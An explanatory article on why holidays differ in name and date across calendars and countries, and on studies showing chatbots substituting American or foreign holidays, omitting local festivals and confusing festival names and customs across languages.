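# How chatbots get holidays wrong across languages: festival names, dates and customs

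## Why holidays have different dates and names in different places

People ask chatbots in many languages which festivals are important, when they fall and what families do on the day. Chatbots sometimes list American holidays for someone who asked in Korean, leave out a festival that the asker's whole region keeps, or give the wrong date, name or custom for a festival they include. To mark an answer wrong, one needs to know what is correct, and many questions about holidays have more than one correct answer. "When is Christmas?" has at least three (25 December, 6 January and 7 January), and Ramadan started on different dates in Riyadh and Cairo in 2026.

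### Days off, religious days and customs

The English word "holiday" can mean a public holiday, a religious observance or a popular custom, and these do not always coincide. A public holiday is a day off under the law of a country or region. Ukraine's public holidays, for instance, are listed in Article 73 of its Labour Code, according to Rubryka's *Zelensky signs law shifting Christmas celebrations away from Russian Orthodox Church* (2023). Public holidays can also differ between regions of the same state. Easter Monday is a bank holiday in England but not in Scotland. A religious observance is a day that a faith keeps, whether or not it is a legal day off. Jewish families in France keep Passover, for example, although it is not a public holiday there. Popular customs include Valentine's Day, when millions of people buy flowers but still go to work.

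One festival can belong to more than one of these categories, with a different date in each. Eid al-Fitr, the feast at the end of the fasting month of Ramadan, began in Saudi Arabia on 20 March 2026. But private employees' four days off started on the evening of 18 March, according to the labour ministry dates in The Financial Express' *Saudi Arabia declares Eid-ul-Fitr will begin on Friday* (2026). The right answer to "When is Eid?" therefore depends on whether the person asking is planning a prayer or a business trip.

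### Solar, lunar and lunisolar calendars

A year does not contain a whole number of lunar months (full cycles of the moon's phases). The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Introduction to Calendars* distinguishes three types of calendar by how they handle this mismatch.

A solar calendar follows the seasons rather than the phases of the moon. The Gregorian calendar, the civil calendar in most of the world, is solar. Its months are set by convention at 28 to 31 days, and 25 December falls in the same season every year.

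A lunar calendar follows the phases of the moon, not the seasons. The moon takes an average of 29.53 days to go through its phases, so the twelve months of the Islamic or Hijri calendar last about 354.4 days, roughly 11 days less than a solar year of about 365.2. Every Hijri date therefore falls about 11 days earlier each Gregorian year. Ramadan began on 24 September in 2006 and on 13 September in 2007, according to Ohio State University's *Lecture 11*. By 2026 it had moved back to February, and it takes about 33 years to pass through all the seasons. Some institutions use a calculated version of the calendar for civil purposes, which the U.S. Naval Observatory's *The Islamic Calendar* describes. Its months alternate between 30 and 29 days, for a total of 354, and 11 years in every 30 have an extra day. The average year is 354.37 days, very close to the length of twelve lunar cycles.

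Lunisolar calendars also have lunar months, but they occasionally add a whole extra month to catch up with the sun. Nineteen solar years last almost exactly 235 lunar months, which is seven more than 19 twelve-month years contain, so seven of those years need a thirteenth month. The Hebrew calendar adds one every two or three years. Passover always begins on the 15th of the Hebrew month of Nisan, which was 13 April in 2025 and 2 April in 2026, and is 22 April in 2027, after an extra month. These added months keep Passover in spring, whereas Ramadan can fall in any season. The Chinese calendar is also lunisolar, as are the religious calendars of India. The India Meteorological Department publishes yearly tables of festivals for the Indian calendars, but many local variations exist alongside them.

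### Four ways of setting a date

In any calendar, lawmakers and religious authorities can set a holiday's date in four ways. They can name a day of the month, name a weekday by its position in the month (such as the fourth Thursday), calculate the date, or wait until someone sees the moon. A holiday whose Gregorian date changes from year to year is called a movable feast.

| Way of setting the date | Holiday | 2026 | 2027 |
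|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Christmas, Gregorian calendar | 25 December | 25 December |
| Fixed date | Christmas, Julian calendar | 7 January | 7 January |
| Numbered weekday | Thanksgiving, United States | 26 November | 25 November |
| Numbered weekday | Thanksgiving, Canada | 12 October | 11 October |
| Calculation | Easter, Western churches | 5 April | 28 March |
| Calculation | Easter, most Orthodox churches | 12 April | 2 May |
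| Observation | First day of Ramadan, Saudi Arabia | 18 February | about 8 February |
| Observation | First day of Ramadan, Egypt | 19 February | about 8 February |

The simplest example is Thanksgiving, which the United States and Canada celebrate under the same English name but more than six weeks apart. Americans celebrate it on the fourth Thursday of November (the 22nd to the 28th), and Canadians on the second Monday of October (the 8th to the 14th).

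### The two dates of Christmas

Christmas has a fixed date, and most churches agree on it: 25 December. They disagree about which day 25 December is.

Julius Caesar's calendar, the Julian, has a leap day every fourth year. That makes its year slightly too long, and over the centuries the spring equinox drifted away from 21 March. In 1582 Pope Gregory XIII corrected the drift by removing ten dates, so 15 October followed 4 October in the places that changed at once. He also dropped the leap day in century years not divisible by 400. The years 1700, 1800 and 1900 were therefore leap years only in the Julian calendar, and each widened the gap between the two calendars by a day. The gap is now thirteen days, so churches that still follow the Julian calendar celebrate Christmas on 7 January. In March 2100 the gap will grow to fourteen days, and their Christmas will then fall on 8 January.

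Orthodox churches celebrate Christmas on different dates partly because of a calendar change in the twentieth century. In 1923 an inter-Orthodox meeting adopted a revised Julian calendar that practically matches the Gregorian. The Associated Press (2026) reports that most churches in the Greek tradition now use it, as do the Romanian and Bulgarian churches, and that they celebrate on 25 December with Catholics and Protestants. The Russian, Serbian and Georgian churches kept the old calendar and celebrate on 7 January. The Ethiopian Orthodox Church also celebrates on 7 January, and the Armenian church on 6 January. The common statement that "Orthodox Christmas is on 7 January" is therefore wrong for a Greek or a Romanian.

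Christian Today's *Why do some Christians celebrate Christmas on 7 January?* lists Russia, Belarus, Moldova, Serbia, Montenegro, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Egypt among the countries where 7 January is a public holiday. Egypt's holiday follows the Coptic Orthodox Church, whose members make up roughly a tenth of the population, according to The New Arab's *Why are some Middle Eastern Christians celebrating Christmas in January?* (2026). Some other Egyptian churches keep a different date from their counterparts abroad. Egyptian Catholics celebrate on 25 December, while Egyptian Protestants join the Copts in January, according to Cairo 360's *Understanding The History Of Orthodox Christmas On The 7th Of January*.

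Even a fixed holiday date can change quickly, as Christmas did in Ukraine. The country had recognised both 25 December and 7 January since November 2017, according to Centre UA's *Draft bill #9431 of June 28, 2023*. On 14 July 2023, parliament passed a law that made 25 December the only official Christmas, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it on 28 July. The law also moved Statehood Day from 28 to 15 July and the Day of Defenders from 14 to 1 October, each thirteen days earlier. The Orthodox Church of Ukraine adopted the revised Julian calendar on 27 July, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky signs law moving Christmas in Ukraine to Dec. 25* (2023). Other Orthodox Ukrainians kept 7 January, and according to an article in The Conversation, this divides families whose members belong to different churches. Under martial law, nobody had a public holiday on 25 December 2023. The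 legal date, the church's date and the actual day off could therefore all differ in a single winter, and many lists of Ukrainian holidays still online date from before July 2023 and give a date that no longer holds.

### Calculating Easter

Eastern and Western churches agree that Easter falls on the first Sunday after the first full moon of spring (Cook, 2026). Both set the full moon and the start of spring by convention. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *The Date of Easter* gives the church rules: the equinox is always 21 March, the full moon comes from tables, and Easter is the first Sunday after the first such full moon on or after that date. If the full moon falls on a Sunday, Easter is a week later.

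The church's tables can give a different date for Easter than the real moon and equinox would. In 1962 the real moon was full on 21 March, about six hours after the real equinox, which would have put Easter on 25 March. The church's tables put the full moon on 20 March, one day too early to count, so Easter was set by the next full moon and fell on 22 April. A person who reasons correctly from an astronomical almanac can therefore get the date wrong by four weeks.

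For years from 2000 to 2099, the Western calculation of Easter starts with *n*, the remainder when the year is divided by 19. The remainder when 19*n* + 24 is divided by 30 is the number of days from 21 March to the church's full moon, apart from a small correction that affects neither 2026 nor 2027. The multiplier is 19 because the full moon comes 11 days earlier each year, and in a 30-day cycle going back 11 days is the same as going forward 19. For 2026, *n* is 12 and the result is 12, so the full moon falls on Thursday 2 April and Easter on the following Sunday, 5 April. For 2027, *n* is 13 and the result is 1, so the full moon falls on Monday 22 March and Easter on 28 March.

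Most Orthodox churches use the same rule with older tables, and they count from 21 March in the Julian calendar, which is 3 April in the Gregorian calendar. Their formula uses 15 instead of 24. For 2026 it puts the full moon 3 days after 3 April, on Monday 6 April, so Easter is the following Sunday, 12 April. For 2027 it puts the full moon 22 days after 3 April, on Sunday 25 April, so Orthodox Easter moves to the next Sunday, 2 May, five weeks after Western Easter.

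These results match published dates. Van Gent's (2025) Utrecht University calculator gives 5 April for Western Easter and 12 April for Eastern Easter in 2026, and Royal Museums Greenwich's *When is Easter?* gives 28 March for Western Easter in 2027. According to the Greenwich page, Eastern Easter falls one, four or five weeks after Western Easter, but the two can also fall on the same day, as they did on 20 April 2025.

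### Watching for the moon

Easter's date can be calculated for any future year, but the start of Ramadan can't be in countries that rely on sighting, because the month begins there when someone sees the new crescent moon after sunset. No single authority decides this for all Muslims, so each country follows its own procedure (The New Arab, 2026). In Saudi Arabia, teams of observers across the country report to the Supreme Court, which then announces the first day (Crellin, 2026, *Saudi Arabia sets Wednesday start to Ramadan 2026*).

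On the evening of 17 February 2026, Saudi observers reported seeing the crescent moon, and the Ramadan fast began there on the 18th. According to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia starts Ramadan on Wednesday* (2026), the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Yemen began that day too. Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Oman, Tunisia, Turkey, Malaysia and Indonesia began on the 19th. Astronomers had predicted that the moon would not be visible on the 17th anywhere in Asia, Africa or Europe. They were probably right, but 18 February is still the correct date for Saudi Arabia because the fast began there that day. Chinese New Year fell on 17 February 2026, at the same new moon, but its date did not depend on a sighting because the Chinese calendar uses the moon's calculated position.

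The split lasted to the end of the month. Saudi Arabia celebrated Eid al-Fitr on 20 March, while ARY News' *Eid-ul-Fitr 2026 announcement made in India and Bangladesh* (2026) gave 21 March for India, Bangladesh, Malaysia and Indonesia. Even within one country, the date can be confusing because an Islamic day begins at sunset the evening before, as the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Selected Islamic Observances* explains. A date given months ahead is a forecast, accurate to within a day or so, and a careful answer would present it as one. The feast's name also varies, with Indonesians often calling it Lebaran and Turks Ramazan Bayramı.

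### One language, many countries and faiths

Holiday dates can differ between places that share a language. In 2026, Ramadan began on different days in Riyadh and Cairo, so the right answer to a question in Arabic about its start depended on where the asker lived. Bengali New Year falls on 14 April in Bangladesh and usually on 15 April in the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal. It therefore helps to think in terms of a locale, meaning a language together with a country or region, such as Bengali in India or Bengali in Bangladesh. A chatbot can often tell only the language from the wording of a question. Even the locale is not always enough, since Catholics and Copts in Cairo celebrate Christmas about two weeks apart.

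A chatbot still has to answer, and it does so using a language model, a program that developers train on an enormous collection of text by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. The model composes an answer piece by piece from patterns it learned in training, so it is more likely to produce a holiday or date that was common in the text than a rare one. Many current chatbots can also search the web or consult a calendar before they reply, but they do not always do so.

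## Foreign holidays listed and local festivals left out

Someone who asks in Korean for a list of public holidays probably wants Korean ones, but may not say so. Such a question is implicit because only its language hints at a country or culture, whereas an explicit question would name Korea. A chatbot can get an implicit question wrong by giving a foreign holiday where the person expected a local one (substitution), or by leaving out a holiday that people in the locale would expect (omission). In a list of fixed length, these errors usually occur together because each foreign holiday takes a place that a local one could have had.

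### One question in ten languages

The best-known evidence comes from three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked each model, "Please list 10 public holidays for me," in English and in translation. They did the same for songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, history and mountains. The final version (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

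The researchers tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI offered mainly to developers, and the better-known ChatGPT and GPT-4. They typed the questions into OpenAI's web pages and copied the answers by hand to see what an ordinary user would see. They added no instructions and named no country, since most chatbot users know nothing about writing prompts and just ask in their own language.

The paper names ten languages besides English: Chinese, French, Russian, German, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Italian, Indonesian and Hindi. But Hindi is missing from the table of translated prompts and the tables of scores, so the published results cover English and nine other languages.

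The researchers looked up each item on the lists in Wikipedia and gave a point if it belonged to the culture of the language they had asked in. The total out of ten is the In-Culture Score.

### Thanksgiving in Chinese and Arabic

ChatGPT gave these lists in Chinese and Arabic. The last column has the Chinese list from text-davinci-003, the oldest of the three models.

| | ChatGPT in Chinese | ChatGPT in Arabic | text-davinci-003 in Chinese |
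|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New Year's Day | Christmas | Lunar New Year |
| 2 | Valentine's Day | New Year's Day | Lantern Festival |
| 3 | Women's Day | Valentine's Day | Tomb-Sweeping Day |
| 4 | April Fool's Day | Labour Day (1 May) | Dragon Boat Festival |
| 5 | St Patrick's Day | Independence Day (4 July) | Mid-Autumn Festival |
| 6 | Thanksgiving | Easter | National Day |
| 7 | Christmas | Eid al-Adha | Valentine's Day |
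| 8 | Halloween | Eid al-Fitr | Senior Citizens' Day |
| 9 | Lunar New Year | Thanksgiving | Labour Day |
| 10 | Independence Day (4 July) | National Independence Day | Teachers' Day |

ChatGPT's Chinese list includes St Patrick's Day, Thanksgiving and Halloween, but not Tomb-Sweeping Day, Dragon Boat Festival or Mid-Autumn Festival, which are all days off in both mainland China and Taiwan. Mainland China had seven public holidays in 2023, and ChatGPT listed two of them, New Year's Day and Lunar New Year. It also left out Labour Day and National Day. The researchers gave the list a score of 3, presumably because they also counted Women's Day, a half-day holiday for women in China.

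Several items on the list, such as April Fool's Day and Valentine's Day, are not public holidays in the usual sense. ChatGPT seems to have listed well-known special days more generally, and it chose mostly days that are well known in the United States.

The Arabic list is a little better because it includes both main Muslim feasts, but they come seventh and eighth, after Valentine's Day, American Independence Day and Easter. Christmas, at the top, is a public holiday in some Arab countries, but Thanksgiving is not one in any. The Islamic New Year and the Prophet Muhammad's birthday, which are days off in much of the Arab world, are missing. The last item, "National Independence Day", has no country or date, so a reader in Morocco or Jordan could not use it to plan.

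ChatGPT also listed Thanksgiving when asked in French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Italian. French speakers in Canada celebrate Thanksgiving in October, but ChatGPT's French list gave the American date in November.

ChatGPT had information about the three missing Chinese festivals. The older model listed all three, and ChatGPT did too when Wang and colleagues named Chinese culture in the question. ChatGPT left them out when the language of the question was the only cue to China.

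### Scores by language

The paper's main scores for the non-English languages, averaged over all eight topics, are 3.1 out of ten for text-davinci-003, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 1.2 for GPT-4. The models did considerably better on holidays. The table gives the scores for holidays alone, with the averages from a later repeat in the last two columns.

| Language | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT, mean of three repeats | GPT-4, mean of three repeats |
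|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Chinese | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| French | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| German | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Indonesian | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Japanese | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Korean | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Italian | 10 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Arabic | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Russian | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Average without English | 7.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

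The oldest model had by far the highest average. In seven of the nine languages it scored between 8 and 10, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored between 1 and 6. The newer, generally more capable models were therefore much more likely to give a German or Japanese user foreign holidays.

Arabic and Russian improved instead, from 2 to 4. In Arabic, text-davinci-003 listed neither Eid but included American Independence Day, United Nations Day and an "International Self-Discipline Day". Its Russian list had Victory Day on 9 May alongside Thanksgiving, St Patrick's Day, a King's Birthday and a "Madison Week". The newer models did better but were still poor in both languages.

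Wang and colleagues use "cultural dominance" to mean the tendency to answer questions in other languages with items from English-speaking culture, and conclude that GPT-4 shows it most. The holiday scores support that ranking only weakly. GPT-4 is just half a point behind ChatGPT on average, and at least one of its marks looks wrong. Its German list scored 3 but contains six public holidays observed throughout Germany: New Year's Day, Good Friday, Easter Monday, Labour Day, Whit Monday and German Unity Day. Counting all six would raise GPT-4's average to 3.8, almost the same as ChatGPT's. The drop from text-davinci-003 to either newer model is far too large for one mark to explain.

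A high score can also hide omissions. In Japanese, text-davinci-003 scored a perfect 10 by listing ten real Japanese public holidays, but Japan has sixteen. The list runs from New Year's Day to Mountain Day on 11 August, so someone using it to plan a trip in September or November would find none of the holidays in those months. A request for exactly ten holidays forces even a model that knows all sixteen to leave some out.

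### Asking again, and asking for songs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it picks each word partly at random. To check that the first results were not a fluke, Wang and colleagues asked later versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 the questions three more times. They used OpenAI's interface for programmers, with a moderate randomness setting.

Scores were low again in the three repeats. ChatGPT averaged 3.4 over the nine languages, compared with 3.9 on the web page, and GPT-4 averaged 3.0, compared with 3.4. ChatGPT's score for any one non-English language varied by at most two points across the repeats, and its Japanese score was 2 every time.

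Scores changed more between the web page and the repeats. GPT-4's Italian score rose from 1 to an average of 3.3, and its Russian score fell from 4 to 1 in all three runs. The repeats used different versions of the models, which may explain the changes. A single score for one language is therefore weak evidence about that language, although the general pattern is stable. The researchers did not repeat the test with text-davinci-003, so its much higher scores rest on one list per language. It would be surprising if seven high scores were all luck, but nobody can now estimate how much they would have varied.

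When the researchers asked ChatGPT for ten songs, it scored 0 in all nine non-English languages, both on the web page and in every repeat. Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" was on eight of the nine lists. Holiday scores never fell to 0, partly because countries share holidays more than they share singers. New Year's Day earned a point in every language under the marking rules, and Christmas and 1 May are days off in many of the places concerned.

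Some of the points for holidays therefore required no local knowledge. ChatGPT's score of 2 in Japanese probably came from New Year's Day and Golden Week, a run of holidays in late April and early May. Golden Week is the only item on ChatGPT's list that a person in Japan would recognise as particularly Japanese. The other items included Easter, Halloween, Thanksgiving and Singapore's National Day.

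### A tour of national days

Singapore is an odd country to find in a list that American culture supposedly dominates, and GPT-4's lists have many more such items. In Italian it gave these ten:

- New Year's Eve, with the date 1 January
- Independence Day, 4 July
- the National Day of France, 14 July
- German Unification Day, 3 October
- Bastille Day, 14 July
- India's Independence Day, 15 August
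- the National Day of China, 1 October
- Australia Day, 26 January
- Canada Day, 1 July
- Brazil's Independence Day, 7 September

GPT-4's list in Italian includes the same French holiday twice, under different names, but omits Italy's Liberation Day and Republic Day. Only two of the listed dates, 1 January and 15 August, are public holidays in Italy. Italians celebrate the feast of the Assumption on 15 August, but GPT-4 gave India's holiday for that date. It also gave India's holiday in Korean, although Koreans celebrate their liberation from Japanese rule on that day.

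English-speaking culture accounts for only part of this substitution. Of the nine foreign entries in the Italian list, three come from the United States, Australia and Canada, one from each. The other six come from France, Germany, India, China and Brazil. GPT-4 also listed Bastille Day when asked in English, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Russian.

GPT-4's Indonesian list fits the idea of cultural dominance well. Half of its entries are US federal holidays: Martin Luther King Jr. Day, Presidents' Day, Independence Day on 4 July, Veterans Day and Thanksgiving. Indonesia's own Independence Day is listed last, and neither Eid appears, although almost nine in ten Indonesians are Muslim. The older text-davinci-003 listed both Eids, the Prophet's birthday, the Buddhist festival of Vesak and Pancasila Day, which marks the founding principles of the Indonesian state.

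One could argue that the Italian list is not wrong. The request was for ten public holidays and didn't specify Italian ones, so a selection from around the world is a possible reading. GPT-4's English list was also international, with Bastille Day, German Unity Day and Diwali. On this view, the model treated everybody alike, and English speakers scored higher partly because holidays from several English-speaking countries counted for them.

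However, learning when Brazil became independent would not help an Italian much. Wang and colleagues assume that people who ask in their own language want answers from their own culture, and for public holidays that seems right in most cases. A chatbot that mixed countries on purpose could at least say so and ask which country the person meant. The objection is a better argument against the name of the problem than against its existence, because some of these lists default to America while others don't favor any one country.

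### What newer models do

All of these lists are about three years old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the ten-holiday question with models from 2025 or 2026, so the scores above may not describe current chatbots. Two more recent tests are similar enough to be informative.

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 44 questions that name no country. They asked the questions in twelve languages and compared the answers with the facts in 49 locales. One group of five questions covered the calendar, including "How many public holidays are there?", which days make up the weekend and when the fiscal year starts.

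In languages other than English, about 67% of responses to these five questions gave the American answer. Some of this is expected, because the American answer is often correct elsewhere too, as with Saturday and Sunday being the weekend in most of the world. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated that such overlaps would produce the American answer 47% of the time, so the models gave it about 19 percentage points too often. The excess was 30 points for questions about the state and the country, but only 5 points for questions about law.

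The kind of mistake may also have changed. Across all 44 questions, the models replaced the local answer with the American one in an average of 6.5% of responses, and gave both the correct local answer and the American one in 17.5%. An Indonesian who gets both answers is better off than one who gets only the American answer. But only one question concerns holidays, and it asks for a number rather than names, so the test does not measure whether a model would leave out Eid or the Dragon Boat Festival.

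*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (2025) gives the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that included each country's holidays and festivals when the question did not name a country.

| Country | Share of answers with its holidays or festivals |
|---|---|
| China | 84% |
| India | 80% |
| United States | 80% |
| Canada | 76% |
| South Africa | 76% |
| Mexico | 56% |
| Ghana | 44% |
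| Thailand | 36% |
| Japan | 24% |
| Ethiopia, Iran, Morocco, United Arab Emirates | 20% each |
| Indonesia, Nigeria, South Korea | 0% |

These answers look more like GPT-4's list of different countries' national days than the American holidays it listed for Indonesians. China and India appear as often as the United States. The same model favored Americans far more when naming sportspeople, including them in 96% of answers, compared with 20% for Chinese and 0% for Indians.

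Even answers that covered more countries never mentioned a festival from Indonesia or Nigeria, which together have about half a billion people. The table counts countries in the answers without separating them by the language of the question, so it is not directly comparable with the In-Culture Scores. It still suggests that a model can stop favouring America and yet omit the same countries every time.

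### Festivals left out within one country

A model can get the country right and still leave out the festival that matters most to the person asking. India's regions have different festivals, so a correct list of "Indian holidays" can omit Durga Puja, the main event of the year in Kolkata.

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, divided India into five regions (North, South, East, West and Central) and recruited five people from each who had spent most of their lives there. In October and November 2025, all 25 answered the same 611 questions about everyday life in their region. The researchers accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five participants agreed on it. Of the 515 questions with an accepted answer in at least one region, 109 were about festivals and rituals, more than about any other subject.

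All five regions gave the same answer on just 2 of the 109 festival questions, or 1.8%. That was the lowest rate of the eight subjects; for traffic and transport it was 22.6%. The figure somewhat overstates the differences between regions, because a question also counted as a disagreement if people within a single region disagreed. The researchers were also strict about names, treating Pongal, a harvest festival in the south, and Lohri, its counterpart in the north, as different answers.

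Examples of the disagreement include participants' answers about which festival was the main one in their region and what time of year shops offered the most discounts.

| Region | Main festival | Season for discounts |
|---|---|---|
| North | Diwali | Diwali |
| South | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal |
| East | Durga Puja | Durga Puja |
| West | Ganesh Chaturthi | Diwali |
| Central | Diwali | Diwali |

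Diwali, the festival of lights, is the obvious answer for India as a whole. A model that always gave it would match three regions out of five on the main festival, but would miss Durga Puja, which honours the goddess Durga, and Ganesh Chaturthi, which honours the elephant-headed god Ganesha. Customs also differ. People in the South named jallikattu, in which men try to hold on to a running bull, as a harvest festival game, while people in Central India named kite flying.

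Madhusudan and colleagues tested which region models treat as typical, using 79 questions that had different answers in at least three regions. Of these, 18 were about festivals and rituals. They presented the regional answers as multiple-choice options without naming the regions, and told the model only that the question was about Indian cultural practices. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered each question 30 times with the options in random order.

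A model with no regional preference would have chosen each region about 20% of the time. All eight models chose Central India (24.7% to 28.8%) and North India (22.4% to 26.1%) more often than that, and the West (12.9% to 17.7%) and the East (13.3% to 18.9%) less often. These percentages cover all eight subjects together, so the preference on festival questions alone could be stronger or weaker. The questions were in English, so the language gave no hint of the region.

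The researchers then named the region in the question, as in "In South India, what is...?" Across all subjects, only 13.4% to 20.9% of the models' answers were fully correct. Most of the others were partly correct, and the marking rules took off half a point for any significant extra detail, even if it was true. The researchers examined 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the only problem with 89 of them was extra detail. Depending on the model, 10.6% to 17.8% of all answers were wrong outright.

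The multiple-choice test is better evidence that chatbots leave out local festivals, but it made the models pick a single option, so they could not choose an answer from North India without rejecting the one from East India. In an ordinary conversation a chatbot could mention both Diwali and Durga Puja, and the study did not measure how often it would.

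## Wrong names and wrong customs for religious festivals

A chatbot can list the right festivals for a country but call them by names people there don't use, or describe customs from a different festival. Both mistakes often come from translation, because festivals rarely match one to one between languages.

### One festival, many names

On the tenth day of the last month of the Hijri calendar, Muslims remember Abraham's willingness to sacrifice his son. The feast is called Eid al-Adha in Arabic, Kurban Bayramı in Turkish, Idul Adha in Indonesian, Tabaski in much of West Africa and Bakrid in much of India. "Eid al-Adha" would be a correct name to give a reader in Senegal, but the reader might be looking for "Tabaski". Listing both as separate holidays would be an error, similar to GPT-4 giving Italians the same French national day twice.

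Some names for the same festival differ only in spelling, and others refer to one part of it. When Madhusudan and colleagues compared answers from different parts of India, they counted "Diwali" and "Deepawali" as one festival. They did the same with "Raksha Bandhan", the festival when sisters tie a thread around their brothers' wrists, and "rakhi", the word for the thread.

A festival's name can also contain an everyday word, such as the Arabic *eid*, which means any feast or holiday. Christmas is *eid al-milad* (feast of the birth), Valentine's Day is *eid al-hubb* (feast of love), and *eid milad* is an ordinary birthday. English speakers use "Eid" only for the two main Muslim feasts, so keeping the Arabic word in an English translation would make Valentine's Day sound Islamic.

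Language models have trouble with Arabic names that double as ordinary words. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked models to pick out a name from a short text. In Arabic texts, Meta's Llama 3.3 found 81% of Arab place names and 96% of Western ones. In English versions of the texts, it found 99% of the Arab names and almost 100% of the Western ones. The gap in Arabic is partly because many Arab place names are also common Arabic words, and the models did worse on those. The researchers tested the names of people, places, foods and several other things, but not festivals.

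### One name, different festivals

The opposite problem occurs when one translated name covers several festivals. "Lunar New Year" can mean Chinese New Year, Seollal in Korea or Tết in Vietnam. The three festivals usually fall on the same day, but in 2027 Chinese New Year is on February 6 and Seollal is on February 7, because the new moon comes a few minutes before midnight in Beijing, when it is already the next day in Seoul.

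Lunar New Year customs differ between countries. Koreans bow to their elders and eat *tteokguk*, a soup with sliced rice cakes, while Vietnamese families make *bánh chưng*, a square cake of sticky rice wrapped in leaves. Translating Seollal, the Korean festival, as "Chinese New Year" names the wrong country and may also lead a chatbot to describe the wrong food. "Lunar New Year" avoids the first mistake but doesn't tell the reader which festival is meant. Using the local name with a short explanation would avoid both problems.

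A borrowed label such as "Chinese Valentine's Day" for Qixi can change a festival's meaning even more. Qixi falls on the seventh day of the seventh Chinese lunar month, which was 19 August in 2026. It celebrates a weaver girl and a cowherd who can meet only once a year, on a bridge of magpies across the Milky Way. Young women traditionally prayed that night for skill at needlework. The label has some basis, because many couples in China now exchange gifts on Qixi, but it suggests a Chinese version of a Western day in February. Some English writers also use it for the Lantern Festival instead.

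Even people who test chatbots use such labels. *SPAN* (2025), which tests how well models convert dates between calendars, includes "Chinese Valentine's Day" in its list of 21 festivals. It also uses "Persian New Year" for Nowruz, which Kurds, Uzbeks, Kazakhs and many Afghans celebrate too.

Shared names can also lead to arguments about whose festival it is. In February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service said that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, answered sensitive questions differently depending on the language, according to The Korea Times' *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese* (2025). When asked about Dano, a Korean festival on the fifth day of the fifth lunar month, DeepSeek called it a Korean tradition in Korean but a traditional Chinese holiday in Chinese and English, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hải Dương. The agency said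 that ChatGPT and a chatbot from the Korean company Naver gave the same answer in every language, as Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin* also reports.

Translation may explain part of this. Dano shares its date and its Chinese characters with the Dragon Boat Festival, so a Chinese question using those characters would normally be about the Chinese festival. That doesn't explain the English answer if the question used the Korean name. The evidence is also thin, consisting of a few answers that an intelligence agency chose to publicise.

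### Easter eggs at Eid

In the most detailed study of misplaced customs, *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate 60 English school maths problems and adapt them to the pupils' culture. The translations were for pupils in India (Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi), Pakistan (Urdu and Sindhi) and Italy (Italian and Sicilian). The prompt always named the country, so the models didn't have to guess it from the language.

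The researchers followed 309 items from the English problems, such as names, foods, currencies and events, through all 1,260 translations. This gave 6,489 coded items across seven languages and three models. They recorded whether the model had kept each item unchanged, replaced it with a local equivalent, made it more general, turned it into a different type of thing or left it out. A second person independently coded 966 of the items and agreed with the first coder on 91%.

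| Models compared | Same kind of change | Same resulting item |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 77.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini and GPT | 71.5% | 43.4% |
| All three | 62.5% | 33.5% |

Two models can disagree without either being wrong, as when one renames Sarah "Giulia" for Italian pupils and another calls her "Chiara". But the choice of model affects which culture pupils read about, and cultural events were among the items on which the models agreed least. The English problems mention only four such events, which become 84 items across all the translations. The models kept 24% of these and replaced 37% with a local equivalent. They made the rest more general, changed them into something else or dropped them.

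Suchdev and Lovato also measured variety using entropy, which is higher when a set contains many different items in similar numbers. Entropy fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. It fell most for people's names, by an average of 2.64 bits, which is equivalent to dividing the number of equally common names by about six. The variety of festivals could also fall if a model turned every Western holiday into Eid or Diwali.

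In Urdu and Sindhi, an Easter egg hunt became an "egg search competition on Eid". Easter is not a major festival in Pakistan, so replacing it made sense, but egg hunts are not an Eid tradition. A teacher could have kept the arithmetic the same and had the children count their *eidi*, the money that adults give them at Eid, instead.

The models also confused regions that share a language. For Bengali-speaking pupils in India, they used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 currency items (76%), although the prompt specified India. In Hindi, they used Indian rupees every time. One Bengali translation replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. A model that makes such errors might also give Indian Bengalis the Bangladeshi date for Bengali New Year.

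The currency figure is strong evidence of a regular error under this prompt. The egg hunt is only an example, because Suchdev and Lovato do not say how many translations included it or which model wrote them. They coded what changed but not whether the change was appropriate. Neither coder knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, although they consulted colleagues about unclear cases. The study used only one prompt, and newer models have since replaced the mid-2025 models it tested.

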